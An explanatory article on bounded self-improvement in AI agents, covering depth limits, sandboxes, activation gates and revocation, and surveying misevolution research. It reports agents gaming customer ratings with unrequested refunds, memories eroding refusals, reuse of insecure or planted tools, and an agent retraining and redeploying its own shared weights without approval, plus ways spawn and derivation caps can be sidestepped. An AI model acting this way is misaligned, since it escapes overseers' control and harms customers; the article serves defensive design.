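# Bounded self-improvement for AI agents: depth limits, sandboxes, activation gates and revocation

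## How agents extend themselves, and what can be limited

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal by repeatedly acting and observing the result until it meets a stopping condition. Some agents also extend themselves as they work by writing small programs for later use, starting further agents to share the work, and editing the software that runs them. Each addition can make the next one easier, but it can also pass a mistake on to everything built on it. Bounded self-improvement allows this process but limits how many generations deep it goes and what a new program or agent can access. It also requires each change to pass checks before taking effect and gives people a way to withdraw it afterwards.

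### The parts of an agent

The model is a large neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training. On its own, it only turns text into more text. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), counts a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when somebody calls it once. The software that supplies the loop is called the harness. It gives the model its instructions, turns the model's requests into actions such as opening a file or running a command, and feeds back the results.

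A tool is a program or service that an agent can call, such as a search engine or a test runner. A skill is a stored set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent reuses in later tasks. A child agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work. It may run on the same model as its parent and have some or all of the same tools.

Suppose a coding agent repairs a company's web service. Customers report that the booking page fails, so the agent reads the error logs, corrects the faulty function, runs the tests and installs the new version on a server. That last step, deployment, takes a dozen commands in an exact order, and the agent gets the order wrong twice. It then writes a script that runs the commands, adds a page of instructions on when to use it, and stores both. The script is a tool, and the script and instructions together make a skill, in this case a deployment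 helper. A month later the service develops three faults at once, so the agent starts a child agent for each. All three can call the helper.

### The cycle of self-extension

An early example of the whole cycle is the agent in *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which plays the video game Minecraft and keeps a growing library of programs. The model, GPT-4, proposes a task that suits the agent's surroundings, inventory and record so far. The harness fetches the five stored programs whose descriptions best match the task, and the model writes a new program, which can call the old ones. The harness runs the program in the game and returns error reports and game messages, for instance that the agent is seven iron ingots short. A second instance of GPT-4 checks whether the agent has completed the task. If not, it criticises the attempt and the model revises the program. After four failed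 rounds, the agent moves on to another task. If the agent succeeds, it adds the program to the library under a description of what the program does. GPT-4's weights do not change, so anything the agent gains from one task to the next is stored outside the model.

To test the library, Wang and colleagues put Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it three attempts at each of four unfamiliar tasks. It completed all twelve attempts with the library and eleven without it. The library also made it faster, cutting the rounds of prompting needed from 30 to 18 for a golden sword and from 26 to 18 for a compass. AutoGPT, a different agent, completed none of the twelve attempts alone and four with Voyager's library. These are small numbers from a game, but they suggest that a stored skill can be useful to an agent that did not write it, which matters once agents share skills with their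 child agents.

A stored procedure does not always help. On the SkillsBench benchmark, which Chen and colleagues cite, human-written skills raised the success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while skills written by language models brought no measurable gain.

The repair agent goes through the same cycle when it writes, stores and reuses its deployment helper. It can then build on the helper, for example by writing a release script that calls it, monitors the error rate for ten minutes and reinstalls the old version if errors rise. Each round of new skills built on the previous round is a generation, and so is each new version of an agent that an earlier version produced. The chain of predecessors behind any skill, version or agent is its lineage. The release script has the helper in its lineage, and if the helper installs files in the wrong place, the release script will too.

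### Four things an agent can change

Repairing the booking page changes the web service but not the agent. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) count a revision as improving the agent only if it changes something that later runs use. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists the parts that can change as the model, the context and memory, the tools, and the overall architecture. A slightly different division is more useful for setting limits: skills and tools, child agents, the harness, and the weights.

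Skills and tools are the easiest parts of an agent to change. A new script works from the next task on, and an engineer can read it. Some agents can change their tools even sooner. Live-SWE-Agent, one of the systems in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), revises its own tools while working on a software problem.

Starting a child agent creates another place where existing skills can run, though it may not add any new ones. The child may run at the same time as the parent, and on a task that the parent has described badly. The parent also has to decide what the child receives. If the repair agent passes on its whole library by default, a child started to correct a spelling mistake on the booking page also gets a deployment program.

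The harness needs more care because an edit to it can change the checks in the loop that runs the agent. Researchers often count skills and tools as part of the harness, but a new script leaves that loop unchanged. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a system called AIDE² rewrite a research agent's harness for eight days while the models stayed the same. The system proposed 99 rewrites. It tested each working candidate on a set of research tasks under a fixed budget, and accepted it only if it scored better than the best version so far on data that the candidate could not read. Seven rewrites passed, raising the score from 0.703 to 0.778. A harness that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

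Changing the weights means training the model, which an agent generally cannot do if it only reaches the model through another company's interface. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *MetaRSI / RSI2* that a harness edit takes effect at once and needs no training, while a change to the weights stays with the model whatever harness surrounds it. Agents can already run such training. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, which managed the later training stages of a model with 30 billion weights for several weeks with no person in the loop, although people had set its objective and the range of changes it could try. It placed 8th of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard.

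### From proof to trial

The idea is much older than language models. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gave self-improvement a mathematical form. It describes a hypothetical machine that replaces its own program only after finding a proof that switching now promises more future success, on a formal measure, than leaving the code alone. The new program may replace the proof searcher as well. The machine must pass over every improvement it cannot prove, and such proofs are rarely practical, so later systems used trials instead. Two examples from 2023 are Voyager and *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023), which applied a code-improving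 program to its own code. By 2025 coding agents were editing their own codebases. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that on samples from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, the Self-Improving Coding Agent's score rose from 17% to 53%, and that of the agents in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) rose from 20% to 50%.

### Bounded and open-ended improvement

All these systems improve themselves, but in different senses. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which it also changes the criteria or mechanisms of improvement and has no fixed external reference. Nearly all the papers in their survey study the bounded kind. The repair agent's self-improvement is also bounded, as long as its helper is judged by tests that someone else wrote.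 If the agent could rewrite those tests and judge its next helper by the new ones, it would be moving toward the open-ended kind.

Liu and colleagues put the line in a different place, and their notation makes the difference easy to see. Let *X*ₖ be the thing that changes at step *k*, *F*ₖ the feedback, and *I*ₖ the improver, meaning the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. One step is then

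*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ; *F*ₖ).

If the improver *I* stays the same at every step, the agent may get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself. Liu and colleagues call a process recursive self-improvement only when the improver also changes and later generations use the revised version.

STOP meets that condition in a small way, because its improver is applied to itself: *I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*), where *L* is the language model and *û* is the average score that an improver achieves on a set of tasks. The experimenters choose the number of rounds in advance. Average performance on fresh problems rose over one to three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Zelikman and colleagues say this is "not full recursive self-improvement", since the language model does not change. STOP is also still bounded in the sense of Chen and colleagues, because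 *û* stays fixed. AIDE² is harder to label. Srikanth and colleagues call it recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits, but the same agent proposed the rewrites throughout the main run.

Testing whether a revised improver is better takes a separate experiment, and few groups have run one. Srikanth and colleagues had one of AIDE²'s discovered agents propose rewrites and compared it with the original proposer, using three runs of 50 steps for each. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The discovered agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps rather than 40, but with so few runs they call the result inconclusive. MetaRSI-v1, the system of Tan and colleagues, did better. Liu and colleagues report that, from the same starting system and with matched budgets that exclude the update itself, an updated improver gained 7.2 points in the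 second round, against 4.9 without the update, and 26.2 against 20.7 over five rounds. The gain per round shrank both with and without the update. These results give some evidence, from one system, that an improver can improve with diminishing returns, but none that the process speeds up as it goes.

That evidence also comes from a narrow range of work. Of 45 systems that Tan and colleagues surveyed, 69% improve against a target that a machine can easily check, such as a test suite or an answer key. Salvaggio reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much last year as they would previously have risen in two years. METR also estimates that AI help with coding accounts for 80% of the speed-up, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. These improvements were also made by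 a company's staff working with AI, rather than by an agent revising itself unaided.

Bounding an agent takes more than a fixed evaluator. An agent that faces the same tests every week can still build helpers on top of other helpers without limit, or give every child agent the ability to change the live service.

### Capability and authority

A capability is something an agent can do because of its model, tools or skills, whether or not anyone permits it. Authority is the set of effects on the outside world that the surrounding system permits the agent to have. When the repair agent writes its deployment helper it gains a capability: it can now reliably install software on any server to which it has the address and password. Its authority is the same as before. If the company has issued a password for the test server only, the helper works there and fails on the live one. The company could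 also do the opposite and issue the live password, which would add authority without adding any skill. (Security engineers use "capability" in another sense, for an unforgeable object in a program that confers one specific piece of authority on whoever holds it. Calling that object a capability token avoids the confusion.)

If an agent saves the password for a live service in a helper script, every child agent that can call the script can change the service, although nobody decided that it should. A rule in the agent's own harness is weak protection against this if the agent can edit the harness. Chen and colleagues describe a line of work in which researchers argue that controls have to sit outside the agent's running software, because inputs to the agent can reach any control inside it.

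### Where the four limits act

A depth limit caps how many generations of skills, versions or child agents can follow one another. If the cap on self-made skills is one, the repair agent may write the deployment helper but not the release script that builds on it. If the cap on child agents is one, it may start its three children, but they may not start any of their own.

A sandbox is an environment with outer controls that keep the code inside from reaching specified resources. The repair agent would test its helper in a sandbox on a copy of the web service, with no access to the live server or customer records. Each child agent would work in a similar sandbox.

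An activation gate is a check that a new capability must pass before the agent can use it. The check takes place after the agent writes the helper and before the helper enters the skill library. For example, a separate program might have the helper install and remove a dummy release, and an engineer might read the script.

Revocation withdraws a capability or authority after it has been granted. Suppose the three child agents are at work when the company finds that the helper skips the database backup. The company can remove the helper from the library and cancel the password it used, or restore the whole library to an earlier version (a rollback). But by then the release script may depend on the helper, and each child agent may have its own copy.

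## What goes wrong when self-extension is unchecked

An agent that keeps what it learned from one task can carry a bad habit into the next. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes in an unintended direction and causes harm. One example in the paper is a customer service agent that stores its past conversations and their customer ratings. Refunds earn high ratings, so the agent begins to offer them to customers who haven't asked, even though no attacker has interfered.

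### Telling misevolution from other failures

In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, the repair agent might open a bug report and obey a hidden command to copy the customer database. Harm that comes from the agent reusing its own work is misevolution. For example, the agent might write a script to collect error logs on the test server, where all the customers are invented, then run it a month later on the live server and copy real addresses into a file that the whole company can read.

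Other flaws exist before any self-improvement. If the model tends to write scripts that do not check file names, the repair agent will write them even when its skill library is empty. To see whether self-improvement caused a harm, researchers can run the same agent on the same task with and without its accumulated material, and attribute only the difference to self-improvement.

Misevolution also differs from the harm that researchers cause on purpose when they train a model on insecure code. They choose that training data and could take the bad examples out. Shao and colleagues point out that nobody has this control when an agent gathers its own experience, and that a safety test of the agent as it was on release day may not hold for what it becomes later. (An agent that merely gets worse at its job as its library grows has a performance problem, which is a separate matter.)

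They examine four routes: the model's weights, the memory, the tools and the workflow (the sequence of steps in which the harness calls the model). They do not examine child agents.

### What agents learn from their own memories

Shao and colleagues tested the effect of memory with SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarizes the strategies behind its past attempts and reads the summaries before new ones. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and spent three rounds working on faults from SWE-bench. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious software. It refused 99.4% of them without the summaries and 54.4% with them. The share it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

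Memories built only from harmless tasks can make agents more likely to comply with harmful requests. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on seven models by giving them such memories and then asking them to do harmful things in a web browser. GPT-4o complied in 37% of cases without memories and 51% with them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 17% and 22%. Because longer prompts can make a model less careful whatever they contain, the researchers also tried replacing the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The rates were then 38% for GPT-4o and 17% for Claude, so the content of the memories caused most of the rise.

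Zhao and colleagues think the reason is that memories of successful tasks describe how to get things done but rarely when to stop. This explanation fitted most of the cases they read in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In the others, the memory had only helped the agent format its output correctly, which let it complete a harmful task it had previously failed. Such cases made up 5% of GPT-4o's failures in the browser test but 39% of Claude's in a test with household tasks, so some of the measured loss of safety reflects greater competence. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but made the agents refuse harmless requests too.

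In these experiments someone still has to make a harmful request, so a drop in refusals is less of a risk for a company whose agent takes tasks only from its own engineers. The refund problem can arise without such a request. Shao and colleagues studied it with 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions, the feedback they received, and a new request. None of the models they tested gave an unsafe answer without the records, but with them, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had earned good feedback over what the customer or company needed in more than 60% of cases. In one medical case, the agent told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply.

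The change can be sudden. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the agent's behaviour held steady until round 60 and then collapsed. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the 40-case test on eleven newer models. The two groups share members and both work at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so this is not an independent check. They measured the share of test requests that received an unsafe answer, as judged by another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They call this the attack success rate, although nobody attacks the agent in this test. The table gives the average over the eleven models.

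| Field | No memory | With memory | With memory and a safety warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

In sales, more than half of the final rate of unsafe answers was present from the start. The clearest case of misevolution is customer service, where GPT-5.2 went from giving no unsafe answers to giving only unsafe answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave none in any field, with or without memory, so the effect is not inevitable. Each field had only about ten cases, so one answer changes a model's score by about ten percentage points.

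A warning in the prompt achieves little, as the last column shows. Kimi K2 and Seed-OSS did worse in sales with the warning than without it. Shao and colleagues had somewhat better results when they told agents to treat memories as references and decide for themselves. The unsafe rate in their 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, and SE-Agent refused 66.9% of malicious requests, up from 54.4% but still far below the original 99.4%.

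All these histories were short, and the researchers wrote them so that the bad shortcut worked. Real feedback is noisier. Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to deployment and got the opposite result. For 48 hours they let agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, read and post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents could edit their own SOUL files, which hold their core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to agents on four models and tried 30 prompt injections on each. The injections' success rate fell on all four models, from 53% to 33% on the weakest and from 3% to zero on the strongest. A likely reason is that 34 of the 100 most popular posts on the network were about safety. Experience can evidently make an agent more careful, but the company running the agent may not control what experience it gets.

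An activation gate would suit the refund problem. Before each new batch of memories takes effect, the company could test the agent with it on a fixed set of customer requests and reject the batch if the answers get worse. If the gate missed a bad batch, restoring the memories from round 50 would undo the damage, except for refunds already paid. The deployment checklist in Shao and colleagues includes both measures. Capping the number of generations would help less, since a single bad memory seems to have been enough to cause the problem.

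### Tools that outlive their first task

A stored tool that was harmless in the task an agent made it for can be dangerous when the agent reuses it. Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 cases of two tasks each. In one case, the agent first unpacks an ordinary archive and may save a tool for doing so. It then has to unpack a second archive, whose contents could overwrite files outside the intended folder. Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o.

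These failures had two causes. In 34.5% of all cases the tool itself was insecure. In another 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, usually because it skipped a check. Something similar happened when an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which could be used to identify the patients.

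An activation gate that inspects each new tool could catch insecure ones, but it would not stop a sound tool that the agent later misuses. A sandbox could prevent some of the harm from misuse. If the unpacking tool can write to only one folder, a malicious archive cannot overwrite files elsewhere, even if the agent forgot a check. Shao and colleagues suggest scanning every new tool and having a second model check it at each reuse, but they did not test either measure.

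Liu and colleagues ran a two-task test of the same size. Their tool reuse rate is the share of cases in which the agent reuses its stored tool on the second task and the outcome is unsafe. It ranged from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and averaged 43%. The rate they report before self-improvement is zero by definition, since an agent with no stored tool cannot reuse one. A fairer comparison would be with an agent that writes a new script for the second task, because it might well make the same mistake. The test therefore shows that agents store and spread insecure code, but not how much of the harm storing it causes.

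Agents can also take tools from strangers. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7.28% of them and GPT-4o refused 0.27%. Using a corresponding measure, Liu and colleagues found that agents adopted between 82% and 95% of malicious projects. This is an attack, because somebody has to plant the code. It counts as misevolution only in the loose sense that the agent was looking for ways to extend itself.

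Warnings worked much better here than for memory, though only on some models. When Shao and colleagues told agents to assess a project's safety first, refusals rose to 69.0% on the most cautious model and from 2.70% to 68.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A similar reminder from Liu and colleagues cut adoption from 95% to 3% on Gemini 3 Pro and from 86% to 3% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but adoption on Seed-OSS stayed at 89%. The same reminder did not reduce Claude's reuse of its own insecure tools, which stayed at 40%. Perhaps models are less likely to judge their own code unsafe than someone else's.

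Code from a stranger needs a sandbox first and an activation gate second. Malicious code may pass the gate because it can lie dormant during a test and become active later. If the sandbox has no customer data and no outside connection, the code can steal little and can't send out what it takes.

A user can also plant the harm through an ordinary-looking task. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks a coding agent for a script that sends local settings files to an outside address, and has the agent save it as the team's standard. When someone later asks for the standard scripts on a new machine, the agent installs that one too. The attacker is no longer involved by then, so the installation looks like misevolution even though it resulted from an attack.

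The experiments covered four real harnesses, Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw, all running the model MiniMax-M2.7, with several methods of turning experience into skills. Each run mixed nine malicious tasks with nine harmless ones, then wiped everything except the skill library and gave the agent three more harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of harness and method stored unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the final tasks. On OpenClaw, checking skills both when the agent wrote them and when it retrieved them cut that harm from 21.3% to 4.0%. This setup is more realistic than the 25-case tests because it uses real harnesses, but few companies would face an attacker who writes half the tasks their agent learns from.

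### Changes to the harness and the weights

A harness edit that looks harmless can make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, to improve a coding agent over 20 rounds. AFlow rated each workflow by its score on programming exercises. The highest-scoring workflow asked the model for three separate solutions, then combined them or picked the best. On requests for malicious software, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share carried out rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The selection step favoured detailed answers, so it chose a working attack over a harmless imitation. Adding an instruction to consider safety reduced the share carried out only to 77.5%.

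The agent already complied with more than half of the malicious requests before any rewriting, and the new workflow raised that share. The experiment still resembles ordinary practice in one important way, because the developers measured only what they wanted to improve. An activation gate that tested even a few dozen harmful requests would have exposed the increase before the new workflow took effect.

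A model's safety declines more gradually when it trains on material it generated itself. Shao and colleagues tested models from Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model learns by solving coding problems it sets itself. All were less safe afterwards, although the problems contained nothing openly harmful. Safety trended steadily downward over 200 training steps, with checks every ten steps. A limit on the number of generations would have helped, because each further step did a little more damage. Repairing the damage was harder, and a round of safety training afterwards raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to only 62.75%. SEAgent, which trains itself to operate a computer, lost its tendency to avoid phishing websites.

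In all these cases people had set up the training. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which the AI security company published in September 2026, describes a coding agent that decided on its own to run training. The researchers used an open-weights model, which a company can download, run and retrain on its own machines. One copy powered the coding agent and another powered an application that turned plain English into a query language. Irregular had invented the language, so the application initially scored 0%.

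The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly, without mentioning training. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights and training software, and it could deploy a new model. It concluded that the model was at fault, trained it further and deployed the result. Because the application and the agent used the same weights, the agent had also replaced the model that future instances of itself would run on.

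According to Irregular, capable models proposed training even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. Agents were more likely to propose training when they could reach the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application offered a clear fix in ordinary code. The experiments show that an ordinary maintenance request can lead to self-replacement. They are weaker evidence of how often this would happen in a real company, because they used a language that no model had seen, which makes training unusually attractive.

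The other conditions are realistic. Companies run open-weights models themselves to save money and keep data secure, and may well use one model for several jobs. It is unusual, though, to let a maintenance agent both change the weights and deploy them. Each is a normal engineering task, but as Irregular notes, the two together can produce a lasting change that nobody separately approved.

Irregular therefore proposes two controls. The company should decide whether the agent's task includes changing the model, and it should have a procedure for evaluating and approving any new model before use. A sandbox that lets the agent run the model but not overwrite it can enforce the first control. The second is an activation gate, which is difficult to build because training can change behaviour in ways that nobody thinks to test. In further experiments, the agent retrained the model and removed a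 refusal it had learned, and the change reached every service and agent that shared the weights. A depth limit would prevent this only if it were set to zero, because a single replacement is enough to cause it.

The retrained model could also memorize sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the original source, so deleting the source would not fix the problem. The company would have to restore the old weights everywhere, which it could do only if it had kept a copy that the agent could not change.

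## Limits on generation depth

An agent can extend itself by starting other agents, building new skills on old ones, or replacing itself with a new version. Each of these has its own depth, and a cap on one does not limit the other two, so a company has to decide which steps to count before it sets a depth limit.

### Three kinds of depth

Spawn depth is the number of layers of child agents below the first agent. The first agent is at depth zero, its children at depth one, and their children at depth two. The harness can easily track depth because it starts every agent itself, but the count resets with each new session.

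Derivation depth is how many skills or tools in succession the agent made with the help of earlier self-made ones. If *H*(*s*) is the set of self-made skills that helped to make a skill *s*, then

*d*(*s*) = 1 + the largest *d*(*h*) among the skills *h* in *H*(*s*),

or simply 1 if the set is empty. The repair agent wrote its deployment helper from scratch, so the helper has depth one. The release script that calls the helper has depth two.

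Version depth is the number of times in a row that an agent has produced its own replacement. An agent that retrains the model it runs on and deploys the result, as Irregular's coding agent did, reaches a version depth of one.

Suppose the company caps spawn depth at three and sets no other limit. On Monday the repair agent starts a child to fix the payment page. The child starts a second agent to reproduce the fault, and the second agent starts a third to reset the test database. The third agent cannot start any more agents, but it can write a reset script and save it to the shared library. On Tuesday a new session begins with the repair agent back at spawn depth zero. It loads Monday's script, and one of its new children uses that script to write a larger one that rebuilds the whole test server. If agents build on the previous day's script every working day for a month, derivation depth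 reaches about twenty, while spawn depth never passes three and no agent breaks a rule.

Some designs include this route on purpose. *AgentSpawn* (Costa, 2026) describes a coding system in which a child's successful skills can enter its parent's library for later use.

The other caps have similar gaps. Even if the company bans self-made skills, the agent can still start hundreds of child agents. A new version of the agent may also not inherit the old limits. If the spawn cap is set in a file the agent can edit, the agent can remove it in a single self-revision.

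To enforce a cap on derivation depth, the harness would have to store each skill's depth where the agent can't change it, and keep it between sessions. Determining which skills helped create a new one is harder. The harness could count every self-made skill that the agent loaded during the session. But the repair agent loads its deployment helper almost every day, so nearly all its later skills would start at depth two, including those unrelated to deployment. If the harness instead counted only the skills that the new one calls, the agent could copy the helper's code into the release script and bring the script's depth back to one.

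### Current limits on child agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets child agents nest up to three layers below the main conversation by default, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. At the third layer, Claude Code withholds the tool that starts agents, so the child has to do the work itself. Users can change the limit, and setting it to one turns nesting off. *Claude Code and Agent SDK Subagents*, by rickhigh, quotes release notes that put the limit at five layers when nesting first shipped.

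A separate limit stops the agent from starting another child while 20 are running. The attempt fails, and the model receives an error message with an instruction not to retry. Anthropic does not limit the total number of children in a session. If the agent always had 20 children running and each ran for ten minutes, it would run 960 in eight hours.

There are also several exceptions to the limit of 20:

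- It does not apply in sessions that use an effort setting called ultracode.
- A user can always start a copy of the current conversation with the /subtask command, even when all the places are full.
- The harness does not check the limit when the agent resumes a child that had already finished, so resumed children can push the number past 20.
- Agents in workflows (scripts that direct many agents) and in agent teams follow limits of their own.

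The actual number of copies can therefore be much larger than the defaults. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), current as of November 2026, gives a maximum of a thousand copies in a single run.

OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives five layers as both the default and the maximum depth. Each agent can have up to five active children, not counting any that those children start.

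Research systems have settled on similar depths. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) studies agents that write a script to start child agents. Each child has its own files and tools and can start more agents. The default limit is three layers, but the number of children is set in the script and has no fixed cap. One test document had 1,772 entries, and the parent could start an agent for each. Costa proposes three layers and four children at a time, arguing that the extra coordination in deeper trees may outweigh the benefits. The best depth remains an open problem.

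All these limits count running agents, but not how many earlier self-made skills a new skill builds on or how many times an agent has replaced itself.

### How many agents a cap allows

If every agent starts *b* children and the cap is *d* layers, the total number of agents, including the first, is

*N* = 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ.

If each agent creates five children, one initial agent and three layers of descendants total 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. The table shows how quickly the total grows.

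| Children per agent | One layer | Two layers | Three layers | Five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 63 |
| 5 | 6 | 31 | 156 | 3,906 |
| 20 | 21 | 421 | 8,421 | 3,368,421 |

OpenClaw's default settings permit up to 3,906 agents. Few tasks split into five parts at every level, so real trees should be much smaller. Most of the agents in a full tree are in the last layer, so with five children per agent, lowering the cap from three layers to two removes 125 of the 156 agents.

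A depth cap does little to limit how many children each agent can start. An agent that starts 1,772 children directly has a spawn depth of only one. To control costs, a company would also need to cap the total number of agents or total spending.

Extra agents can still be worth the money. Costa reports that AgentSpawn used an average of 134,000 tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task, compared with 87,000 for a single agent. But it completed 67% of tasks rather than 45%, so the cost per completed task fell from $2.30 to $2.10. These figures warrant some caution because the paper leaves part of the design to "a full implementation" and gives a child agent's time limit as ten minutes in one place and thirty in another.

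If the deployment helper skips the database backup, 156 agents can repeat the mistake, so they add risk as well as cost. How much harm they do depends on what each agent may change, which a shared risk budget could limit.

### Making each delegation smaller

A fixed cap blocks useful delegation as readily as pointless delegation. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026), a paper on managing a coding agent's memory, proposes a rule to prevent one pointless kind, in which an agent passes its entire task to a child with the same instructions. The child does the same, and the chain grows forever without any agent doing the work.

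Under one rule, a child agent that wants to start another must declare which part of the work it will hand over and which part it will do itself. If it can't name a part to keep, the harness rejects the request and tells it to do the task directly. For example, a child assigned to repair the payment page could ask another agent to reproduce the fault, then make the repair itself.

The rule does not apply to the first agent, or to read-only agents that cannot start others. It also exempts an agent that splits its work into separate tasks for several children at once, because they work in parallel and do not form a chain.

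Ehrlich and Blackman argue that this makes a fixed depth limit unnecessary. To see why, give each task a size in whole units of work. If every delegation hands over less than the agent received, the sizes form a falling sequence:

*w*₀ > *w*₁ > *w*₂ > … ≥ 0.

If each delegated task must be smaller than the one before it, and sizes are whole numbers that cannot fall below zero, a task of size ten allows at most ten delegations in succession. If fractional sizes were allowed, an agent could always hand over half of what it received, giving sizes of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and the chain would never have to end.

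The guarantee also depends on the declarations being true. Suppose a child agent hands over "repair and test the payment page" and keeps "summarize the result". A harness that checks only whether the child has named some work to keep will accept the request. The next agent can hand over the same repair and keep a summary too. Every agent claims to have passed on less than it received, but the repair is as large as before, so the chain can continue indefinitely. This can happen without deception if the model treats a trivial job as a real share of the work.

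Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation in their evaluation, which used questions about long documents. Such questions split easily into parallel pieces, which the rule exempts, so they were probably not a hard test of the rule.

Even if every declaration is true, the process may take a great deal of work to finish. An agent with 1,000 files could split them evenly between two children, which do the same until every agent at the bottom has one file. The tasks shrink at every step, and the process stops after ten layers, but by then there are 1,999 agents. It therefore makes sense to combine the rule with a fixed cap, which the harness can enforce without relying on the model's declarations.

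### Limiting capacity instead of depth

Counting steps is a crude way to limit growth, because one large edit can change an agent more than a hundred small ones. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) consider limiting growth itself and ask when an agent that keeps changing how it learns can still learn reliably from examples.

How well success on past examples predicts success on new ones depends on capacity, which is how many different patterns a family of prediction rules can fit. For yes-or-no questions, one measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the family can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, the family of rules that answer yes to every number above some threshold has a VC dimension of one. These rules can give either answer for a single number, but none can give yes to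 the smaller of two numbers and no to the larger. A family with a very high VC dimension can fit almost anything, including random errors, so its success on past examples is weak evidence of success on new ones.

The theorem considers every family of rules that the agent could reach by following its own policy for accepting changes. The agent is guaranteed to learn from enough examples, whatever their source, if and only if a single finite number limits the capacity of all those families:

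sup VC(*H*) < ∞, taken over every reachable family *H*.

If the agent's capacity has a limit *K*, its error comes within roughly √(*K*/*m*) of the best possible error under that limit, where *m* is the number of examples, so more data can make the gap as small as needed. If capacity has no limit, no fixed amount of data is enough for all the families the agent might reach.

This result depends on strong assumptions. The examples must be independent and come from a source that never changes, and only one part of the agent may change at a time. The agent accepts an edit only when it can prove that the edit immediately improves its own measure of success. The repair agent would break the first assumption as soon as its fixes affected which faults appeared the next month. There is also no obvious way to measure the capacity of a growing library of scripts, although for some neural networks the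 number of weights gives an upper limit on capacity.

Wang and colleagues turn the theorem into a rule that accepts an edit only if the new version stays under a capacity cap chosen in advance and lowers the error on separate validation examples by at least 2*ε* + *τ*. *ε* is the largest likely gap between measured and true error, and it is doubled because the old and new measurements may both be off by that much. With high probability, every accepted edit then reduces the true error by at least *τ*, however many edits came before it.

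A capacity cap does not limit depth, because an agent could replace its model a thousand times with others of the same size. In this setting the validation test does limit depth, because each accepted edit must lower the error rate by at least *τ*, which can happen at most 1/*τ* times. If *τ* is 0.02, the agent can make at most fifty accepted edits. A depth cap limits capacity only if each edit can add no more than a fixed amount. Otherwise, a single edit can replace a small model with an enormous one.

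The theorem is about learning, not safety. For example, a customer service agent with limited capacity could still reliably learn that refunds earn high ratings.

### What a cap costs

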